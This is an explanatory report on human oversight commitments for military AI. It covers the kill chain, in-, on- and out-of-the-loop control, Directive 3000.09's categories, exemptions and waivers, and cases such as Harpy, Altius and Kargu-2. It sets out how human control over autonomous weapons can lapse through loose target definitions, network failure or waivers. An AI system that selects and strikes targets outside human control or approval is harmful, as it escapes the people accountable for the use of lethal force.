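# Human Oversight Commitments in Military AI: Control Models, Company Promises and Verification

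## How a decision to attack is made and who has a say in it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search video for vehicles, rank possible targets and steer weapons in flight. The companies that supply this software include weapon makers and general AI companies such as OpenAI, and many promise that a human will still decide whether to use lethal force. Such a promise is an oversight commitment, which is a company's public, contractual or technical undertaking to keep a person in control of the use of force.

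Weapons that strike without a person's command are much older than AI. States agreed rules for contact mines at sea in 1907, and some warships carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically while a sailor watches. The US Defense Department issued a policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. More recently, software has been doing more of the work that comes before a weapon is fired.

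A strike results from a series of smaller decisions by different people, although the phrase "the decision to use lethal force" suggests a single moment. Software can take over some of these decisions while people keep the rest.

### One strike, step by step

Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. The US military's manual for choosing and attacking targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Pentagon has since revised the manual, most recently in April 2026, but has not released the new text. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV and written by Bloomberg reporters who saw the text, says it anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, but still describes humans as starting the action in current practice. The 2018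 steps are therefore probably still a fair guide to who does what, at least on paper.

Suppose a drone crew is hunting for a truck that carries an air-defence radar. The drone has a camera and one missile, and the crew sits at a distant ground station.

The crew first has to find a possible target, either by watching the video for hours or by using software to flag shapes that resemble military vehicles. At this stage, a detection is only what the Joint Chiefs call an "emerging target," which analysts may take forward, keep watching, discard or put on the no-strike list. A crew that relies on the software may never look at what it didn't flag, such as a second radar or a family in the next field.

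The crew identifies the truck, a step the manual includes under "fix", by using more sensors to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. An image classifier may return a label with a confidence score, which a person can compare with other evidence, such as whether the truck is emitting radar signals. By the end of this step, the crew should have a positive identification, a location accurate enough for the weapon, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay exposed. That estimate determines how much time everyone later in the chain has to act.

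Tracking means keeping the truck in view as it moves, and software can do nearly all of it. If the crew loses the truck, they have to go back to the fix step and sometimes to the beginning.

Someone must then select this truck for attack and authorise the strike. The Joint Chiefs use the term "target" to cover both. Staff check that the truck fits the commander's guidance, that the law and the rules of engagement (the force's standing orders on when it may fire) permit an attack, and that no restriction protects the site. They estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the truck and present an option to whoever has the authority to approve it. Software can rank the candidates, calculate the likely damage and propose the weapon. But where civilians may be harmed, the Joint Chiefs forbid anyone to decide "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm passes a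 set threshold, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Firing the weapon belongs to the "engage" step. The order has to reach the crew, the crew has to understand it, and a crew member fires. The missile may then steer itself over the last stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and strikes a target after a person has switched it on, without anyone ordering an attack on that specific target.

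The manual has no separate step for a person who still wants to abort, although it requires checks on the target's identity throughout the engagement in case something changes. In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, said that a person supervising an autonomous system can intervene only if they know what is happening, have enough time to act, and have a working radio link or physical control. When a missile is a few seconds from impact, time is usually the first of these conditions to fail.

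Last, the crew assesses the result. The camera shows whether the missile hit and roughly what it damaged, and software can compare images from before and after the attack. A confirmed miss may lead to a second attack, so an error in this assessment can restart the chain.

Some strikes involve fewer people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out every step, with a much shorter round of coordination and approval. They add that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing depend mostly on surveillance, while targeting and engaging depend mostly on decisions. Software fits most easily into the surveillance steps, where nobody seems to be making decisions. But the person who authorises the strike relies on the results of those steps and would struggle to correct a wrong identification presented as fact.

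A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (meaning that no attack goes ahead until a person approves it) and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement covers selecting targets and releasing weapons, but it does not rule out letting software find and identify targets.

### Automation, autonomy and decision support

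Engineers have no agreed line between automation and autonomy, according to *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer. One workable distinction is that an automated function carries out a choice a person has already made, as cruise control holds a car at the speed the driver set, while an autonomous function uses its sensors to settle something the person left open. For weapons, what matters is whether the person left the target open.

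The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it strikes when the readings match a general target profile, such as the outline of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not know in advance which object it will strike, or precisely when and where. An earlier ICRC paper (2016) explains that "select" can cover the kill chain steps of searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, as well as the final choice.

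The US definition is close. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023), and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. People still disagree about exactly what the term covers, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of agreement as a serious gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons.

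A weapon can be autonomous in this sense without using AI. A landmine meets the ICRC's definition, and the air-defence systems that meet it generally run on simple fixed rules, according to the ICRC. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, would fall outside the definition when a human picks its target, even though it can then carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can lock on to a target that a person has already set.

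A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people but does not itself release a weapon. The ICRC distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons as long as a human makes the decision. However, both can use the same software. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* describes one type of recognition software that can either control a weapon directly or support a person's choice of target.

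The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, drawing on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israeli forces in Gaza had relied on its target lists on a large scale. The Israeli military called the report's figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, meant to aid human analysts and not to replace them. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, has summarised the dispute. Even by the Israeli account, the software contributes to analysis that can lead to an attack. A company could supply a system like this and truthfully say that it does not make autonomous weapons.

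### Who controls what

Before the crew in the radar example sat down, the developer's engineers had chosen which vehicles the classifier can recognise, which images it learned from and how high a score triggers a flag. They had also decided whether the missile has a mode in which it picks its own target, and whether it accepts an abort signal after launch. The developer determines what the system can do but has much less influence after delivery, although it can still change what the system recognises if it keeps updating the software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told his staff in March 2026 that the company does not "get to make operational decisions" about what the Pentagon does with its technology.

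The armed force sets what the system is allowed to do. It writes the rules of engagement and the no-strike lists, trains the crews and decides which weapons to accept into service. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs part of this work. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive applies to the department's own offices, services and commands, not to companies, so its requirements reach developers indirectly, through what the department orders and agrees to buy.

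The commander sets the objective, the priorities among targets, how much risk to accept and who may approve a strike. Intelligence staff assemble the evidence, operations staff run the mission, and a legal adviser gives an opinion on the law and the rules of engagement. The operator works within these limits and may activate the weapon, confirm the target, fire or abort. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises the use of a weapon, directs its use or operates it to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

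When time is short, people in these roles may have only seconds to contribute. A 2026 article on The Cove describes a scenario in which a commander receives an AI-generated recommendation to strike at 02:47. A coalition partner supplied the model, and the partner's analysts, whom the commander has never met, have studied the target for sixteen hours. The confidence score is 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide. The legal officer gets thirty of them and uses some to ask whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's.

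This is a scenario for professional discussion, not a documented strike, so it cannot show how common such moments are. It does show how a commander can have authority without full control. The commander has every right to refuse, but did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it.

### The law that applies to an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every attack, whatever the technology. Later arguments about human control rely on three of its rules.

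- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) and never at soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The crew may strike the radar truck, but not a similar truck full of fleeing families.
- Proportionality: the civilian harm that attackers expect must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Killing dozens of shoppers to destroy one parked supply truck would break this rule.
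- Precautions in attack: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm low, and must cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a bus pulls up beside the radar truck, the crew has to look again and may have to hold fire.

The ICRC argues that these rules presuppose human judgement about the particular situation, and that people cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Part of its reasoning is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand every strike it might make, over the whole area and the whole time it is switched on. The drone crew, by contrast, can judge the truck in front of them.

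Some targets are harder than others to define in a target profile. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops is a military objective only while the army is using it that way, and that condition is hard to include in a profile. An air-defence radar is one of the easier cases because equipment built for military use remains a military objective. The ICRC accepts that using autonomous weapons against such equipment carries a lower risk, and wants a new treaty to prohibit their use against anything else. Much of this is the ICRC's own reading of the law, and it acknowledges that states disagree about which limits the existing rules place on autonomous weapons.

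States are also supposed to conduct a weapons review, a legal examination of a new weapon, before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers must be able to understand and predict what the weapon will do, which is hard when its software learns. The ICRC holds that a change in how the weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new review. Legal scholars still debate whether an update to a decision-support system should also trigger one, and the answer affects how much a review could later prove about a company's promise.

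### Why a company's promise differs from a state's policy

One agreement can contain every form of oversight commitment. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. OpenAI stated publicly that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and it cited its agreement with the department. As a technical measure, it said it would run its models only in data centres, not on devices such as the weapons themselves.

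A state's policy is an instruction to the people who fire its weapons. Officers who ignore it disobey their chain of command, and the state is responsible under international law for what its forces do. A company controls its product and the terms on which it sells it, but it cannot order soldiers to follow its published principles. It also may not learn what happened at the ground station.

A company can do more than a written policy in one respect. If its engineers never build a mode in which the missile picks its own target, no crew can switch that mode on, even if ordered to, until someone rewrites the software. A policy works only if people follow it, and the government that issued it can change it.

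Some company promises are worded so that they depend on government policy. OpenAI promised, as quoted by Transformer, that its models would not take over high-stakes decisions from humans "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department can therefore narrow such a promise by revising its own policy.

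## Models of human control: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

People describe human control of military AI in two ways. Academics, and some companies in their marketing, talk about a person being in, on or out of "the loop". The Pentagon classifies weapons by which targets an operator has selected and which the weapon may select itself. Because the two vocabularies overlap, people often substitute one for the other, which can change what a promise means.

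### The three loops

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the specific target or target group. The drone crew hunting the radar truck works this way. If the crew never gives the order, whether because they have doubts or their screen has frozen, the missile stays on the drone.

With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Suppose the drone could pick out the radar truck and fire unless someone pressed an abort button. The crew might see the same picture as before, but if their screen froze, the strike would now go ahead.

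When humans are out of the loop, a weapon selects and attacks targets after someone activates it, and no one is able or required to intervene. For example, a drone may have flown beyond radio range, so that nobody can stop it, or the link may work but nobody has the job of watching. In both cases, a person still chose where and when to launch the drone.

### The Pentagon's categories

The US categories come from the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which may change. In June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the defense secretary whether anyone had properly analysed the risks of rewriting it so fast (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s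 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version.

Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software can find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. The operator must still decide which targets to engage.

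A "specific target group" is a discrete group of potential targets. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. An operator can therefore select the eight tanks now crossing a bridge and let the weapon determine which to hit first. If the operator instead specifies "any tank of that model", they have not selected a specific target group, and a weapon that searches for such tanks by itself is autonomous.

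An autonomous weapon needs no further intervention once activated. One variety, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The 2023 definition refers to intervention by "an operator", whereas the 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive first came out, referred to "a human operator". Dropping the word "human" probably doesn't change the meaning or allow a computer program to count as the operator, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

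### Where the two vocabularies part

Tan's article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, roughly matches these terms to types of weapon, and the match works for simple cases. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop. That leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

Under US policy, a weapon can be autonomous even with a human on the loop, so the Pentagon would class a drone as an autonomous weapon even if a person supervised every attack it made. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous", although the phrase is common in this debate. A company that renounces fully autonomous weapons therefore has to explain whether it would sell supervised ones.

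Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when a sensor in the nose switches on and the missile steers toward what it detects. The Department of Defense counts these "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous when crews use tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the sensor will find only the selected targets. A human selects the target, but nobody may be able to intervene after launch, and whether the missile hits that target depends on how well the crew predicted what would be in the sensor's view. A human is therefore in the loop until launch and may be out of it for the rest of the flight.

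Some systems fall outside the US scheme. The directive does not apply to mines, although a mine attacks without human involvement once someone has laid it. Nor does it apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only proposes targets can fall outside all of the categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and updating the definition to fit. Tan raises a related concern that it is unclear which category would cover AI agents that would plan operations and propose courses of action to a commander. The loop terms can be applied to these agents, because a person can approve a plan as well as a shot, but they would not show how much of the plan the person had examined.

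### Four questions about any attack

Most of these mismatches arise because each label combines four facts about an attack that can vary independently: who selects the target, how narrowly someone has described it, how long before the strike a person decides, and whether anyone can still stop the attack.

Software and an operator may both contribute to the choice of a target, as when the operator chooses from a list that the software has drawn up. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement", so software that identifies a truck as a possible target has not selected it, provided the operator keeps the decision to attack. This is a reasonable legal distinction, but it does not measure how much thought the operator gives to the choice.

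The description of a target can be as narrow as "that truck" or increasingly broad, such as "the trucks in that column", "any radar truck" or "any military vehicle". Each broader description leaves more of the choice to the software, even though a person wrote it. The directive puts the boundary somewhere between the column and the radar truck. Tan notes that this boundary is loose because the department has never defined how tightly bound a specific target group must be. Eight tanks on one bridge clearly qualify, and eighty spread across a valley might if an officer can plausibly call them one formation.

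The time between approval of a strike and impact matters because what a person knows about a place goes out of date. Someone who approves a strike three seconds before impact can see whether a bus has pulled up, while someone who approves it forty minutes earlier has to predict whether one will. Neither the term "human in the loop" nor the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon specifies how long this interval can be.

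A person can stop the attack only if the ICRC's conditions are met, which are awareness, time, and a working link or physical control. Without these, a human on the loop has no control. A human in the loop approves the attack beforehand, and some weapons also allow them to abort it afterwards. The White House memorandum requires AI for national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A person who only supervises would meet that definition, so it doesn't support a claim that someone must approve each target beforehand.

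Control "in the loop" is not always stricter than control "on the loop", because choosing a target and being able to stop an attack are separate questions. Suppose one crew fires a homing missile at a single truck behind a ridge and cannot recall it. Another crew lets a drone choose among vehicles on an empty test range while an officer watches with a hand on the abort switch. The missile crew chose its target and specified it exactly. The officer did neither, but can still abort in response to what has just happened.

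### Control set in advance

A commander can also control a weapon by setting limits before launch, usually on area, time and target type. For example, a drone might be allowed to attack only radar transmitters, only inside a ten-kilometre square of desert, and only for thirty minutes before it flies home. Nobody approves its individual strikes, and perhaps nobody can call it off, but the limits rule out most of the ways it could go wrong and don't depend on a radio link.

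The Department of Defense requires testing, training and procedures to give sufficient confidence that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will complete their engagements within a timeframe and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator.

In his letter, as DefenseScoop quotes it, Senator Gallego credits the directive with ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use". That is true but could mislead, because the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who wanted a weapon to hunt for targets across a whole province for a week would be setting limits of a sort. Those limits could be judged too wide only under some other rule, such as the law on precautions.

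Limits on target type are less clear than they look. The directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons from its most senior level of review when they defend drones or uncrewed vessels and attack only "materiel", meaning equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that a robot dog carrying supplies might qualify. Its makers could give it an autonomous cannon to defend itself, and if it wandered near enemy tanks it could fight them so long as it didn't target humans, even though the tanks would have people inside. Kallenborn also thought that "defending" could be read too broadly, since nearly any attack by a drone in enemy territory could be described as self-defence.

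A strict limit can partly make up for a looser one. A broad target type may be tolerable in a small area that the commander has just checked, while a wide area calls for a target that is very hard to confuse with anything civilian. But limits set in advance don't adjust to changes during the mission. If a family takes shelter beside a radar ten minutes into the mission, an attack on the radar would still be within the limits on area, time and target type.

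### The definitions on hard cases

A ship's close-in defence gun is the most familiar weapon of this kind. In automatic mode, the gun fires when its radar detects an object and its software classifies it as an incoming missile. The crew may have switched this mode on hours earlier. A sailor can stop the firing, but only by spotting a mistake in the few seconds the gun takes to act. The gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the directive exempts it from senior review when it fires at equipment to protect a crewed ship from "time-critical or saturation attacks". The case for allowing it rests mainly on limits set in advance. The gun covers a small area around the ship, and very few civilian objects fly towards a warship at missile speed.

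The "on the loop" label is harder to apply to larger air-defence systems. Breaking Defense reports that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot often have a fully automated mode too, for attacks too fast and numerous for a person to handle. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to networked defences whose weapons are not at the site they protect. Breaking Defense interprets this to mean that the supervisor can now be somewhere else, and that the weapon may still fire if the network fails. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. A network failure can therefore move a weapon from on the loop to out of the loop without changing its official category.

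Israel's Harpy drone goes further. It has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the US definition. That classification doesn't depend on whether its operators could recall it. The Harpy might destroy the same truck that the drone crew was hunting, but the crew would have examined the truck and its surroundings first. The people who launched the Harpy would have decided only that any radar it found in the area was worth destroying. Enemy radar is a fairly safe description to give a machine because the equipment is military and its signal can be detected, but the signal doesn't show who is next to the transmitter.

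Anduril, an American weapons company, has described its Altius drones in ways that fit two different models of control. The drones come in two versions, the 600 and the 700, and when linked through Anduril's Lattice software they can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks as a swarm. Tan reports that Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final call on whether to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. The two accounts are compatible if the marketing describes what the drone can do and the interview describes how people were using it. However, an interview with a company's own chief executive is weak evidence, and it does not show how every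 customer has used the drone since.

A 2021 report by a United Nations panel to the Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. According to Tan's summary of the report, government forces used the drone to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the weapon was fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's precision strikes from start to finish.

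Without a data link, nobody could have stopped the drone late in its flight. That is also true of a homing missile aimed at a truck that someone picked out, so the missing link does not show whether the drone chose its own targets. Showing that it did would require evidence about earlier steps, such as what the operator had marked before losing contact or which mode the crew had switched on. STM's statement does not settle the question either, because a manufacturer's account of how people are meant to use a drone is weak evidence of how soldiers used it in a civil war.

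Tan's last example is hypothetical and probably the hardest. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a "particular formation of enemy tanks" that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the formation fits the definition of a specific target group almost word for word. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

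Whether the swarm may follow the tanks depends on what the commander selected. If the commander selected those individual tanks, they remain selected wherever they go, and the swarm may follow them provided it can tell them apart from others. If the commander selected the formation, the target no longer exists and someone needs to approve a new one. The first reading seems more natural in ordinary speech, but it requires sensors that can distinguish a tank that was in the formation from an identical tank that wasn't. A drone that cannot do this is in effect searching for a type of tank, and a type does not count as a specific target group under the directive. Keeping the swarm inside the original search area would leave fewer tanks to mistake for the original ones, but it would not solve the problem. Tan thinks that the search would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and that it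 is unclear whether the commander would be held responsible for an unlawful attack that followed.

The table applies the four questions to these cases and, for comparison, to the radar-truck crew. A case has two rows where accounts or readings of it differ.

| Case | Who selects the target | How narrow the description is | Last decision a person must make | Whether anyone can still stop it | Nearest model |
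|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew and radar truck | The crew | One truck | Just before launch | Until launch; afterwards only if the missile accepts an abort signal | In the loop |
| Ship's defence gun, automatic mode | The gun's software | Anything near the ship that resembles an incoming missile | Switching the mode on, perhaps hours earlier | Yes, within seconds | On the loop |
| Harpy | The drone | Any enemy radar it detects | At launch | Depends on whether the crew keeps a link | Out of the loop, unless someone supervises it |
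| Altius, as Anduril markets it | The drone | Depends on the settings for the mission | Starting the mission | Yes, while the link holds | On the loop |
| Altius, as its maker describes its use | The operator | A target the drone has identified | Just before the attack | Yes, at the point of approval | In the loop |
| Kargu-2, as some analysts read the UN account | The drone | Convoys and retreating fighters | Before the link is gone | No | Out of the loop |
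| Kargu-2, on STM's account | The operator | The operator's chosen target | During the mission | Yes, while the link holds | In the loop |
| Swarm, tanks in formation | The commander | One formation | At launch, on a sighting 20 minutes old | Depends on the link | In the loop |
| Swarm, tanks scattered | Arguably the swarm | Tanks that may have belonged to the formation | The same launch decision | Depends on the link | Disputed |

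### What a weapon can do and what its users may do with it

The Altius gets two rows because a drone's capability does not determine how people use it. Capability is what the hardware and software can do with every function switched on. The authorised mode is the part of that capability that the armed force permits. According to Tan, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use in the field.

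US policy recognises the difference by defining a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to engage, which depends on its designers and users as much as on the machine. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes generally needs the senior approvals that apply to autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding, unless its use falls under an exemption. The Department of Defense then requires commanders to use each weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A crew that switched a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous mode without approval would be breaking the rules, but the weapon would still switch modes.

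Where a company has built an autonomous mode into a system, the engineering determines how hard it is to switch to that mode. If the software is locked, the crew needs a key or an update. If the mode is a setting on the operator's screen, the crew needs only an order to change from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control. An armed force might say of both systems that a person approves every strike. If the company says so after handing over the controls, it is predicting how its customer will use the system.

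Orders can also change quickly in a war. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. Tan reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and knows of no reports to the contrary. That may well be right about what officials have approved so far, but they have a procedure for approving more.

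Outsiders can seldom tell which mode a weapon is in. A sales brochure or test-flight video may show what a weapon can do, but its authorisation is in documents that the Pentagon does not discuss. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required the senior review. By 2023 the department no longer disclosed even that, and it told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for "any particular weapon system".

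## The standards governments use for human control

The Pentagon categorizes weapons by who picks the target, but its categories don't specify how much human involvement is enough. Governments describe that standard in short phrases, which diplomats have argued over in Geneva for more than a decade. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", campaigners and many other states want "meaningful human control", and Britain and the Red Cross each use their own wording. The differences also matter to companies, because some, such as OpenAI, have tied promises to government policy.

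### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment".

In the earlier example, a drone may hunt radar trucks for thirty minutes in one small square of desert. Nobody approves its individual strikes, but the commander has judged whether the mission is worth the risk, where the drone may fly and for how long. The department could decide that this is an appropriate level of judgment for that weapon in that place. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, nor does it ban autonomous weapons. Reviewers can reject a particular weapon, but the directive doesn't prohibit any type of weapon in advance, not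 even one that hunts people.

So the Pentagon's assurance in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop" went further than the directive. The department might not have to change the directive to stop keeping a human in the loop.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

Most of the directive concerns how the department develops, tests and approves a weapon. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things it does that nobody designed it to do. Later software changes need further testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. For weapons that go through senior review, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

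The Department of Defense aims to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which it says doesn't mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. In 2012 it wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but in 2023 it promised only "sufficient confidence" that they would. The newer wording is weaker but more accurate about what a test can establish.

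The weapon goes through two reviews, each by three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering examine it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At this stage they mainly check designs and plans, and they must verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise judgment, that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and that its design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Government lawyers must already have completed a preliminary review.

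Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official among the reviewers. The reviewers must confirm that the controls, training and tactics have been shown to allow appropriate judgment, that a monitoring regime is in place, and that the legal review is complete. If the department later makes substantial changes to the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment, the weapon needs a new review.

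The directive exempts many weapons from review by these officials. Besides the supervised defensive weapons that target only equipment, such as a ship's close-in gun, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

An exempt weapon does not need the senior review but must still meet the design and testing requirements. The department's acquisition rules must also require officials to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding.

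The 2023 directive omits the Department of Defense's 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be unable to choose new targets by themselves if communications fail. This may matter less than it seems, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and would generally need senior review. But reviewers can approve a design that the old rule prohibited.

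Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for the urgent-need waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date for waivers or require the department to announce them. A waiver covers only the review process, so the basic requirement to design for human judgment still applies. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate clause still requires lawyers to review every such weapon, so the change seems to remove only the senior officials' check on the lawyers' work.

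### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a small British advocacy group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Ministers had told Parliament that British weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 replied that the government needed to explain what kind of control it meant. The group specified "meaningful" because it did not think token control was enough, such as when someone presses "fire" because a computer prompts them, with no clear idea of what they are attacking.

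Many states adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives one of the more precise accounts and sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

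In the desert drone example, a family might park beside one of the radar trucks. The commander would want the drone to hold off, but a drone that senses only radar signals can't respond to the family's presence, so it fails the tracking condition. It might pass if its camera could recognise civilians and turn it away, or if an officer could see the picture and call it off. Sealing off the area beforehand might also be enough, because the "system" includes the people and procedures around the machine, and the commander's concern for civilians would have shaped where the drone could fly.

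Suppose the drone kills the family. An engineer at the manufacturer knew that the sensor could not detect people but assumed that civilian safety was the army's responsibility. The commander accepted responsibility for the mission but believed, after a sales briefing, that the drone would avoid civilians. Neither of them both understood the drone's limits and accepted responsibility for its use, so the drone fails the tracing condition as well. Training the commander properly could satisfy that condition without changing the drone.

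Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, and approval doesn't guarantee that either is met. This makes the account more informative than asking whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, but also harder to apply. It doesn't specify how many reasons a weapon must respond to, and even conventional weapons don't respond to all of them, since an artillery shell can't change course to avoid a family. Two governments could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether a particular drone meets them.

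Campaigners have tried to make "meaningful human control" less open to dispute by tying the phrase to specific bans. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, wants a treaty that prohibits weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The treaty would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, regardless of how well humans control them, and require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

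### The Red Cross and British positions

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on their targets and on where and for how long they are used, along with a requirement that someone can supervise the weapon and step in. Because these limits describe the weapon and the mission, an outsider could in principle check some of them, such as how long the weapon stayed active. Predictability is harder to check because the proposal sets no error rate above which a weapon counts as unpredictable, and choosing one would be difficult.

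Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". That can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting limits on it in advance. The ministry also said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, although it has reportedly been rethinking its approach. The British standard is about as flexible as the American one, and "involvement" is arguably a weaker word than "judgment", since a person can be involved in an attack without deciding anything important about it.

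The table applies the four standards to the desert drone and to a similar drone that looks for enemy fighters instead of radar trucks. Nobody approves individual strikes in either case.

| Standard | Drone that hunts radar trucks | Drone that hunts enemy fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | Possible after senior review or with a waiver | Possible after senior review or with a waiver |
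| Context-appropriate human involvement (UK) | Possible, since limits set in advance can count | The phrase alone does not rule it out |
| Meaningful human control (Human Rights Watch's proposal) | Depends on whether the control is meaningful | Prohibited |
| ICRC's proposal | Possible within strict limits, if its effects are predictable | Prohibited |

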